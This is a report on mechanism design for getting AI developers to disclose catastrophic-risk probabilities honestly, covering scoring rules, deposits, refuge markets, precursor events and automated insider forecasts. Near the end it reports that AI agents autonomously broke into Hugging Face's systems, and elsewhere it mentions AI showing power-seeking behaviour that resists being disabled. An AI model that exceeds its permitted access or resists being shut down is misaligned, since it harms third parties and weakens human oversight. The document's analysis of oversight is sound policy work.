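# Mechanisms that reward AI developers for reporting catastrophic risk honestly

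## The reporting problem and the terms needed to solve it

A mechanism for honest risk reporting is a set of rules, fixed in advance, that makes it in a company's best interest to disclose the probability of disaster it actually believes. The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that still work when everyone follows their own interest. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists forecasting competitions, expert surveys, insurance underwriting and clinical assessment among the idea's existing uses. In this report, the companies are the developers of the most capable AI models, and the disasters range from a costly cyberattack to the end of any society that could hold a developer to account.

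A developer knows far more about its models than anyone outside. In August 2026, outsiders learned two things from a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had an internal system, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release and that, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), appears to be more powerful than its best public model. Its filters against bioweapons requests had also not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of chats at 133 million.

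Outside reviewers can narrow this gap only as far as the company lets them. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions to this review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

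The developer also has a stake in what outsiders conclude. When a regulator asks how likely a catastrophe is, a low answer usually serves the developer better, because a high one can delay a release. In a reply that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June out of caution. He estimated that this gave up a good part of a lead of several months. The US government also forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft bill in that article would let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.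 Under such a law, a developer that reported a high probability of a billion-dollar incident would give the government much of the case for blocking its model.

### How developers state risk today

Developers mostly describe risk in words. They publish system cards, which describe a model at its release, and some publish periodic risk reports covering several models. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on a chain of claims that various things are "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". In its best-known conclusion, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ratings for two of the report's four threat models rose, and neither went above "low".

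Ratings of this kind can hide sizeable changes in risk. In February Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Another of its assessments rated the overall risk from a model "very low" but higher than for earlier models, so the label had stayed the same while the risk grew. Nor can anyone show afterwards that such a rating was wrong. A reader might take "low" to mean one chance in a thousand or one in twenty, and both are compatible with a disaster or a year without one.

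This makes disagreement hard to settle even between informed parties. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November about the August edition, drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Both organisations now call the risk low, but it is unclear whether they mean the same probability.

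The policies behind the ratings are no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total score was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. This was often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

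Numerical estimates are available elsewhere, so it is possible to produce one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts for five-year probabilities of catastrophic harm, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average answer was 21.5% if organisations and governments carry on as they are. That figure covers the whole industry, and the study describes its averages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, so it can't be used to determine a single developer's risk. Individual employees also give numbers, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale used words instead, warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity",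 as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported.

No government appears to pay, charge or penalise a developer according to whether its stated probability of catastrophe was honest, though a small or private arrangement may exist. The nearest rules concern documents and conduct. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, while signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send theirs to the EU's AI Office. Fining a developer for breaking its own framework does little to encourage candour, and arguably makes a vague framework safer to publish than an exact one. The US Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026. A draft bill proposed by Anthropic would add tests, public reports, incident reporting and registered outside evaluators,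 according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm's summary does not mention scored forecasts, bonds or compulsory insurance. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a proposal to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, which was also only a draft.

### What an honest report is, and how a payment can produce one

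The *private estimate* is the probability the developer actually believes. The *report*, or declaration, written r in formulas, is the probability it files with the regulator. *Shading* means reporting a probability below the private estimate because the lower number brings a benefit.

A scheme is *incentive-compatible* if the developer does best by reporting its private estimate. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* requires a strong version, in which honesty is best for every type of agent, not just on average across the types a designer expects. The agent in that paper is an AI system, but the requirement makes equal sense for a company, since a regulator rarely knows in advance whether a developer is careful or reckless.

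The main tool is the *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula applied once the outcome is known, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its private estimate. Many natural-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose a town pays a weather forecaster $1 for every percentage point of probability she assigned to the outcome that occurred, and she believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. If she says 70%, she expects $58 (a 70% chance of $70 and a 30% chance of $30). If she says 100%, she expects $70, so the formula rewards her for exaggerating.

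Now suppose the town pays a flat fee and deducts $100 times the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she expects to lose $21 on average by forecasting 70%, $30 by forecasting 100%, and $25 by forecasting 50%. Whatever probability she believes, reporting it minimizes her expected loss, so the town doesn't need to know her belief to get her to report it.

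This result holds only if the forecaster has no other stake in the number she reports. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor festival offers her 40 cents for each point she takes off the chance of rain. Cutting her forecast from 70% to 50% adds $4 to her expected deduction but brings in $8, so on average she gains $4 by understating the risk. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes the conflict between a scoring rule and a stake in the resulting decision as well established in research on markets and competitions. AI developers also have a stake in the decisions that follow from their reports, and much of the work in designing a scheme goes into making the deduction for misreporting larger than the gain from it.

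Honesty in this sense means that a developer reports what it believes, whether or not it is accurate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that the company had not noticed earlier. Before noticing such a gap, a developer could sincerely report its private estimate and still be wrong. Payment can get a company to say what it believes and give it some reason to look harder, but it cannot reveal a problem that nobody has found.

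Some developers might also gain by overstating risk. Warnings can advertise a product's power or help bring in rules that burden smaller rivals more. A warning in a prospectus also gives a company some protection if investors later sue. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports a suspicion that leading companies call for a slower pace because they want relief from the enormous sums they have committed to the race. None of this proves that anyone has inflated an estimate, but a scheme designed only to catch low reports would push some companies to report too high. A proper scoring rule discourages both errors. The forecaster who believed in a 70% chance of rain could expect a worse score from saying either 50% or 100%.

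### The invented developer and its three estimates

From here on, the worked example is an invented company, used to show what each scheme does to the same report. Its figures are made up and do not describe any real developer or estimate anything about the world. The company holds three private estimates for the next 12 months, and it gains $10 million in avoided delay, cost and restriction for each percentage point by which it lowers any estimate it reports.

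| Class of outcome | Meaning | Private estimate | Gain from reporting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor event | A smaller, checkable event that becomes more likely when catastrophe becomes more likely | 20% | $200 million |
| Payable incident | A severe event after which courts, insurers and the developer still exist and can settle claims | 5% | $50 million |
| Unpayable catastrophe | An outcome after which no payment can be made, enforced or enjoyed | 1% | $10 million |

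The three events can overlap, so their percentages need not add up to any particular total. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, is a real example of a precursor event. A regulator could have asked beforehand for the probability of such a break-in. Baker Botts found no damages above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the laboratories' recent incident reports, which suggests that no payable incident on the scale of the draft bill's threshold had happened by early November 2026. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) does report smaller claims, in lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. There can be no past example of the unpayable catastrophe to learn from.

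Ten million dollars a point is probably modest. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 in its prospectus, or about $90 million a day. A restriction would cost a company of that size $10 million if it lost the company just one ninth of one day's sales.

With no scheme in place, the invented developer earns $260 million by reporting zero three times, and doing so costs it nothing, whatever happens next. Real companies are less simple. Anthropic raised its own misalignment rating in August although no rule rewarded it for doing so, and staff can act against a company that reports dishonestly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest, as thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. But an outsider who reads the word "low" cannot tell a scrupulous company from the invented one. Whoever runs a scheme that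 works for the invented company does not need to know which kind they are dealing with.

### The order of the design

A regulator building such a scheme must complete seven steps in order, because a mistake in an early step spoils the later ones.

1. Sort the outcomes into the three classes above. A penalty due after an unpayable catastrophe deters nobody, however large it looks on paper.
2. Choose events that will resolve, which means that a stated rule can settle by a stated date whether each one happened.
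3. Score the developer's reports on those events with a proper scoring rule, and set the penalty high enough to outweigh $10 million a point.
4. Test the record. One forecast of 5% proves almost nothing when the year ends quietly, but a long series of forecasts can expose a habit of shading.
5. Charge for the declared risk, and raise the developer's liability if it declared a low one, so that a low number saves money now and exposes the company to more later.
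6. Secure the payment before it falls due, through a bond or insurance, since a developer that cannot pay its damages has little reason to fear them.
7. Obtain estimates from people other than the developer. Insurers and traders can put a price on payable incidents. For the unpayable catastrophe the regulator has to fall back on methods such as peer prediction, which pays experts according to how their answers relate to one another's and, as *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* notes, does not rely on a verifiable outcome.

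## Why outcomes that never resolve defeat payment after the fact

The weather forecaster stayed honest because she lost money on wet days for forecasting too low a chance of rain, and on dry days for forecasting too high a chance. A developer reporting the chance of a catastrophe that would make payment impossible can lose money only for reporting too high a chance, because nobody could collect anything if the catastrophe happened.

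### The zero report

Let p be the developer's private estimate and r its report, both written as fractions, so that 1% is 0.01. The regulator squares the error in the report and multiplies it by a sum of money, λ, called the penalty weight. If the catastrophe happens, the developer owes λ(1 − r)². If it does not happen, the developer owes λr². A regulator who can collect in both cases imposes an expected penalty of

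pλ(1 − r)² + (1 − p)λr²

which is smallest at r = p. Now strike out the term that nobody can collect. The expected penalty becomes

(1 − p)λr²

which is smallest at r = 0 whatever p is. A developer that thinks catastrophe nearly impossible and one that thinks it as likely as not both do best by reporting zero.

The invented developer privately puts the unpayable catastrophe at 1%. With a penalty weight of $1 billion, it expects to pay the following amounts.

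| Report | Regulator can collect in both cases | Regulator can collect only if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $0 |
| 1% | $9.9 million | $99,000 |
| 5% | $11.5 million | $2.5 million |

About $9.8 million of the honest developer's $9.9 million penalty was due in the world where nobody can collect it. A larger fine makes honesty more expensive. At a penalty weight of $100 billion, the honest report costs $9.9 million in collectible penalties, while the zero report still costs nothing. These figures leave out the $10 million that the developer gains from reporting zero, which is a further incentive to do so.

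Changing the payment formula doesn't help either. If every payment that depends on the report r falls due only after survival, the developer's expected payment is (1 − p) times some function of r. Its private estimate p scales the expected payment but doesn't change which report maximizes it.

### Four ways to go unpaid

Betting on these risks poses at least four separate difficulties, and some are easier to fix than others.

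In the worst case, no one survives, so there is no payer, payee or court, and the algebra above applies in full.

In other cases people survive, but the company or the legal system does not. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a post on using betting markets to guide policy, points out that many disasters that threaten humanity's survival would leave survivors or take time to reach their full effect, as a nuclear winter might. Markets would probably collapse, but not certainly. If the developer's private estimate of the risk is p and the regulator has a probability q of collecting after the catastrophe, the developer's best report is pq / (pq + 1 − p). A developer with a private estimate of 1% therefore reports about 0.5% if q is one half and about 0.1% if q is one tenth. A regulator who knew q could correct for this, but the regulator can only guess q, and the developer may guess differently.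 Securing the money beforehand is more promising because it raises q, and it also helps when a company's assets are too small to cover what it owes.

Third, the event may come too late to matter to the people filing the report. Many of today's executives will have left by the time a forecast for 2040 settles. No penalty will reach them, whether the number was too high or too low, so the $10 million a point that the company gains today determines what they report. The problem is weaker for a company that lasts until 2040, but if it discounts future money at 10% a year, a dollar due in fourteen years is worth only about 26 cents to it now. Shorter-term forecasts and deferred pay can help with these delays, but not if the catastrophe kills everyone.

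Finally, a forecast can resolve on time and still provide almost no evidence of its accuracy. Suppose one developer puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts the same risk at 0.01%. Both expect a year without one. Ten such years in a row shift the odds towards the lower figure by only about 10%, and it would take roughly 300 to favour it by twenty to one. Payment can still work despite this weak evidence if the regulator can collect whether or not the catastrophe happens, because an honest forecaster still expects the best score.

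### Paying before the end

An obvious fix is to make the developer deposit money with the regulator in advance, with a larger deposit for a lower declared risk. The regulator returns the deposit with interest if the year ends without a catastrophe and keeps it otherwise. A developer that privately fears a catastrophe should then hesitate to declare a low risk.

A developer that forfeits a deposit only in a catastrophe it would not survive has little reason to report the risk honestly. If the catastrophe happens, the money would have been just as useless in its own bank account. The developer therefore considers only the outcomes in which it survives, and in those it gets the whole deposit back.

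The one exception is a company that would otherwise have spent the money and enjoyed the results before a catastrophe, because it loses something by locking the money up. For a 1% risk, this loss is at most about 1% of the deposit, or $10 million on $1 billion. But a company whose capital costs one percentage point more than the regulator assumed loses the same amount. If a developer complains about the deposit, the regulator can't tell whether the developer fears a catastrophe or just pays a lot to borrow.

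Bets on the end of the world rely on this exception. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will soon destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then.

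The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems. He has the use of $100 for thirteen years and expects to repay $200 only if the world survives. If he discounts future money at 2% a year above inflation, the bet makes financial sense for him only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35%. At 5.5% or more, it could make sense even if he thought the chance was zero. Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, therefore calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

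The bet reveals much less about Caplan's own estimate. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, he is no worse off for having paid it if the world ends. He says he would have accepted the same odds against the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect afterward in any case. A developer that declares a low risk and pays a deposit is in the same position, so its willingness to pay reveals equally little about its own estimate.

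*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second wager on the same terms. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. That is a real return of about 19% a year or more over less than four years, so Colburn's acceptance is stronger evidence of pessimism. Caplan adds that he has never met anyone expecting AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they obviously should. This seems too quick, because someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% still expects a 90% chance of having to repay the loan.

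Lenders also have reason to be cautious, because they must trust the believer to repay. Econlib (2012) describes the obstacle to being paid in advance as "your own trustworthiness". Collateral would reassure the lender but defeat the purpose, since the believer could no longer spend the money before the catastrophe. Such bets seem unlikely to grow from a few hundred dollars to the size needed to discipline a developer.

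### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed tickets to a shelter, perhaps hidden in a mine, with years of food and power. People could trade the tickets today, and they would keep their value until close to a disaster. Forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers and ten technicians would always live in the shelter, and ticket holders would fill another thirty places for a set period. If traders expected a disaster in that period, they would bid up the ticket price. Nobody would have to pay the winners afterwards, because their reward would be a place inside.

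The price of a ticket would also move with interest rates, general wealth and the local economy. Hanson's later version, in *Compare Refuge, Resort*, therefore pairs each refuge with an equally plain resort that gives little protection. The indicator of disaster is how many resort tickets traders will give for one refuge ticket. Hanson would also sell tickets valid only if the government adopts a particular policy, so the ratio would show whether traders expect the policy to make a disaster more likely.

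But the ratio depends on both the chance of disaster and the protection the refuge offers. Suppose a stay at the resort is worth $1,000 to a buyer, who values being saved in a disaster at $1 million. She will trade two resort tickets for one refuge ticket if the chance of disaster is 0.1% and the refuge is certain to save her, or if the chance is 1% and the refuge has only a one in ten chance of saving her. If an AI system could kill people in shelters as easily as people outside, the refuge would save nobody, and the ratio would not rise even if that catastrophe became more likely.

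Hanson acknowledges that a ticket holder might not reach the refuge in time, or that its managers might refuse to let her in. He replies that the prices are still useful if there is a substantial chance that the managers will honour tickets, and if that chance doesn't depend on the policy in question. He also accepts that someone would have to subsidise the scheme. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* makes the more damaging objection that people who overestimate the risk gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes, so the market does little to correct underestimates. Even a good price would reflect the traders' estimate, whereas the regulator wants to know what the developer believes.

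*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting indirectly, on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Those bets could settle, but today's price would then be a forecast of a later price, and the last traders would still have nobody to pay them for being right about the event. The post also notes that in an extreme future the currency may be missing or changed beyond recognition. That could happen in a very good future as well as a terrible one.

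### What a clean record can hide

If nobody can pay after the event, a regulator might trust developers with long, clean records. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, studied a similar problem in finance and found that a manager with no skill can earn a sizeable share of the fees meant for skilled ones.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), an earlier version of their article, explains the trick through an invented manager called Oz. He opens a $100 million fund and promises to beat government bonds by at least 10% a year. He then sells options that each pay $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year, charging the fair price of $100,000 each. His investors' money and the proceeds let him cover about 111 options, and he keeps all of it in Treasury bills paying 4%. If the event doesn't happen, the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million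 and Oz appears to be a skilled manager. If it does, he pays out $111 million and his investors are left with about $4.5 million. The fund has a 59% chance of lasting five years without a crash, and Oz can expect more than $19 million in fees over that time whether or not it crashes.

An unskilled manager can multiply a fund by any factor x, relative to a benchmark such as bonds, with a probability of at least 1/x. To beat the benchmark by 10% a year for ten years, he must multiply the fund by about 2.59, so he succeeds at least 38.6% of the time. Until the fund crashes, his returns are identical to those of a manager who can beat the market through skill.

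This depends on several assumptions. Investors see the returns but not the positions behind them. The manager can sell options at market prices, and doing so costs him almost nothing. In the basic theorem, the contract never makes him pay for losses. Fees are compared per dollar of expected return. Some later results also assume that he cares only about his average earnings. Foster and Young consider this last assumption mild, because a cautious manager could spread his risk over several funds under different names.

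They also tested the usual remedies. If investors withhold the bonus for ten years, the mimic may crash before he collects it, but if he survives, the fund is so much larger that he still expects about $43 million. Requiring managers to put up money that they forfeit after bad returns hurts the mimic, but any penalty large enough to keep him out also keeps out the skilled manager, because she could earn more by investing that money herself.

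Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, avoid this problem by making managers compete. Investors pool the managers' deposits and redistribute them according to performance, so good managers receive part of what bad ones lose. The scheme works only if nobody can more than double their money in a single period, and Lagziel and Lehrer caution that they are describing "what could be done, rather than what should be done".

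A reckless AI developer has an easier job than Oz because it doesn't need to trade options. It can leave a danger in place and report zero. If the yearly risk is 1%, it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and even at 5% it has a 60% chance. Until a catastrophe happens, its record looks the same as a careful developer's. The finding about penalties applies less well here, because it requires the skilled manager to earn more on her locked-up money than the mimic would. A careful developer needn't be a better investor than a careless one, so deposits might still separate the two where someone can collect after a catastrophe. Foster and Young write in their abstract that postponed bonuses and clawbacks (rules for taking back past pay) won't stop the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies. For an AI developer, this would mean letting outsiders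 examine its models and safeguards.

### Whether the number is worth having

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the assumption made so far, that a regulator would benefit from knowing the private estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability needs some basis before a government can act on it. A car insurer can work out a rate from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, but there is no reference class for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have records of thousands of small impacts and can model the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of AI.

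Narayanan and Kapoor say that without a basis for their estimates, forecasters are guessing, and their guesses differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. We can't tell who is right from their past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Being 95% sure that the first would score better would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under squared error.

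They also suspect that forecasters guess high because the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. After a catastrophe that makes payment impossible, nobody would be left to apply that penalty, and a developer with money at stake has a strong reason to guess low.

Their objections are a strong reason not to treat a developer's 1% as a measured quantity. But the payment problem would remain even if the number were well founded. Suppose it could be calculated from physics that an asteroid had a 1% chance of ending humanity this year, but only one company had the telescope needed to do so. If the regulator could fine the company only when the asteroid missed, the company would still do best by reporting zero, however accurate its private estimate.

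A regulator can rely on a reported number only if both problems are solved, and solving one may not solve the other. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, so that they can be paid within days. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters would still lack a reference class. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* proposes that people instead bet on smaller events, such as nuclear or biotech accidents, which happen often enough that overoptimistic bettors would lose money before any catastrophe that left no one to collect it.

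## Choosing precursor events that can be settled

A regulator can score a developer on precursor events, which are accidents that kill or bankrupt no one but still provide information about the catastrophe. Most things that go wrong at an AI company would make poor precursor events.

### Five tests for a precursor

The event must happen often enough for a regulator to detect bad forecasts from the outcomes. Suppose a developer halves every probability it reports. If its private estimates are all 1%, the regulator would need, on average, about 1,500 settled forecasts before the outcomes favoured the true figure over the halved one by twenty to one. If the estimates are all 20%, it would need about 70. An event that happens to every developer every year is no more useful than one that never happens, because every developer would forecast it at nearly 100%.

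The regulator must also be able to write down how the event could lead to the catastrophe. For example, if an AI agent (a model that acts through software instead of only answering questions) breaks into another company's systems, it has already got past some of its developer's controls. It would also have to do that to cause a disaster on its own.

The event must be one that the developer can suppress only by lowering the risk. Correlation with the risk is not enough. For example, resignations among safety staff might rise and fall with the risk, but a developer scored on resignations could pay people to stay without reducing the risk.

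An outsider has to be able to check whether a precursor event happened. The blog post *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* began as an attempt to write a forecasting question about whether AI companies would break their safety commitments, many of which were as vague as the risk ratings. In its policy, for example, Anthropic promised security that would make it "unlikely" for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal a model. Under the post's lenient wording, that promise would count as broken only if credible reports showed that Anthropic's leaders thought such a theft "not unlikely" and then did nothing about it. Outsiders would probably learn this only if someone leaked the leaders' private discussions.

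Finally, the event should be hard to hide. Events with an outside victim are better than events inside the company, since the victim has its own records and reasons to complain.

### The factor that nobody scores

If the catastrophe can happen only after the precursor, then

P(catastrophe) = P(precursor) × P(catastrophe given precursor).

The invented developer privately puts the precursor at 20% and the unpayable catastrophe at 1%, so it must believe that a precursor would lead to catastrophe 5% of the time. A scoring rule can reward it for reporting the 20% honestly but not the 5%, because nobody will ever settle that forecast. If the developer wants to declare a catastrophe risk of 0.1%, it can report the precursor honestly at 20% and claim that a precursor would lead to catastrophe only 0.5% of the time, which gains it $9 million without changing its score.

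The formula also assumes a single route to disaster. If half of the developer's 1% came from people using its model to make a pathogen, the regulator could not use even perfect forecasts of break-ins to check that half. The regulator needs at least one precursor for each route it worries about.

Adding checkable links shrinks the problem. Suppose an unpayable catastrophe could come only out of a payable incident, and a payable incident only out of a break-in. The developer's private estimates then imply

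20% × 25% × 20% = 1%,

where 25% is the chance that a break-in leads to a payable incident and the final 20% is the chance that the incident becomes unpayable. The regulator can score the 25% in any year with a break-in, which leaves only the last number free. The developer could still cut it to 2% and declare 0.1%. But it would then be claiming that the world can contain 98 out of 100 such incidents, and this depends on governments, networks and hospitals about which the developer has little private knowledge. A regulator could reasonably take the last number from other experts and ask the developer only about the earlier links.

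The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such links systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with proven forecasting records. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and named plausible earlier events that would change it. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with rules for settling them, and considered how each rule might give the wrong answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their estimate of extinction. Because a question's rating depends on both estimates, an event that would change their minds completely but almost certainly won't happen rates as uninformative.

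Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites (p = .025). Even so, learning the answer to the best of them, whether AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, would on average remove only 3.55% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The most informative question of all, at 6.34%, concerns large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response. The most informative events seem to be too severe to happen often, so a regulator has to trade a stronger link to extinction against having more outcomes to score.

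These figures come from eight people, who made some of their forecasts in a minute or less, and they measure what the forecasters expect to find persuasive. McCaslin and colleagues also did not require the links to be causal, which is reasonable for observers but risky for a regulator. One of their questions counts a "warning shot" if, by 2050, developers have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that has shown power-seeking behaviour. A developer facing a penalty for such an event could avoid the penalty by leaving the AI running.

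People who disagree about how dangerous AI is also disagree about which events would be informative. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the most informative questions for worried forecasters tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. A regulator who picked one precursor event would probably satisfy only one camp.

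### Taking the forecast away from the developer

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes having someone other than the developer make the forecast, to avoid the developer's incentives. A government agency or its contractor would build a set of AI "evaluators" with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each evaluator would forecast specific disasters one, three, six and twelve months ahead, assuming the developer's planned work continued. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

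Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting exchange, and lists five things it must specify. His example is a biological disaster. The last column of the table applies the same list to a break-in by the invented developer's agents.

| What the forecast must fix | Abaluck's example | A break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI offers general access to GPT-7 through its programming interface before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | The developer carries on with its planned training and testing |
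| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | An agent reaches files or runs commands that a system's owner had not opened to it |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | 12 months after the forecast |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world | Any outside organisation in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially | The agent broke in without a person telling it to |

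Million-death disasters are too rare to show much about an evaluator's accuracy, so Abaluck would also test evaluators on frequent events such as model release dates, benchmark results for unreleased models and minor security incidents. Some of these would make poor precursors. A developer chooses its own release dates, for example, and they may have little to do with danger. Forecasts of those dates can show whether an evaluator has learned anything from its inside access, but not whether it is right about disasters.

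Abaluck's evidence that AI can forecast well enough comes from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores forecasts by their squared error, so lower scores are better. The benchmark tested different models in July 2024 and in 2025–26, so Abaluck links the two periods through six rounds in which GPT-4.1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a fairly stable 0.015. He finds that the best models have improved (p = 0.013) and now appear to match the median member of the public but still trail superforecasters. That comparison is indirect, because the human forecasts all date from July 2024. Abaluck would supplement the evaluators with superforecasters until the models catch up.

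The plan cannot score a warning that leads to a pause, because the condition in the forecast then never comes true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that when a decision-maker acts on the forecasts, no proper scoring rule can strictly reward accuracy about the options not taken. An evaluator could raise false alarms without losing points. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson adds that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will try to steer the decision towards whichever option is easiest to predict. Hudson removes this incentive by scoring several forecasters against one another, so that one gains only what the others lose. Abaluck already wants several evaluators, so a regulator could adopt this fairly easily.

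The proposal replaces the developer's estimate and offers no reward for an honest one. A developer that fears a pause no longer has an estimate to understate, but it can still hide incriminating material from the evaluators. Abaluck expects this and calls for audits to check that the evaluators see everything. Wilful concealment would bring heavy fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal charges. These penalties might well work, but only if somebody finds what the developer hid.

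### The break-ins of 2026 as a trial

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of the break-in question. It would have resolved "yes" for both OpenAI and Anthropic, though not quickly, and often only because the developer itself had reported a break-in.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the break-in to its systems itself. It disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI named its models as the attacker the next day, ten days after the intrusion according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI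 took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A regulator would therefore have known for five days that a break-in had happened but not whose forecast to settle. Outside confirmation came on 26 August, when two independent research firms published reports alongside OpenAI's own, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

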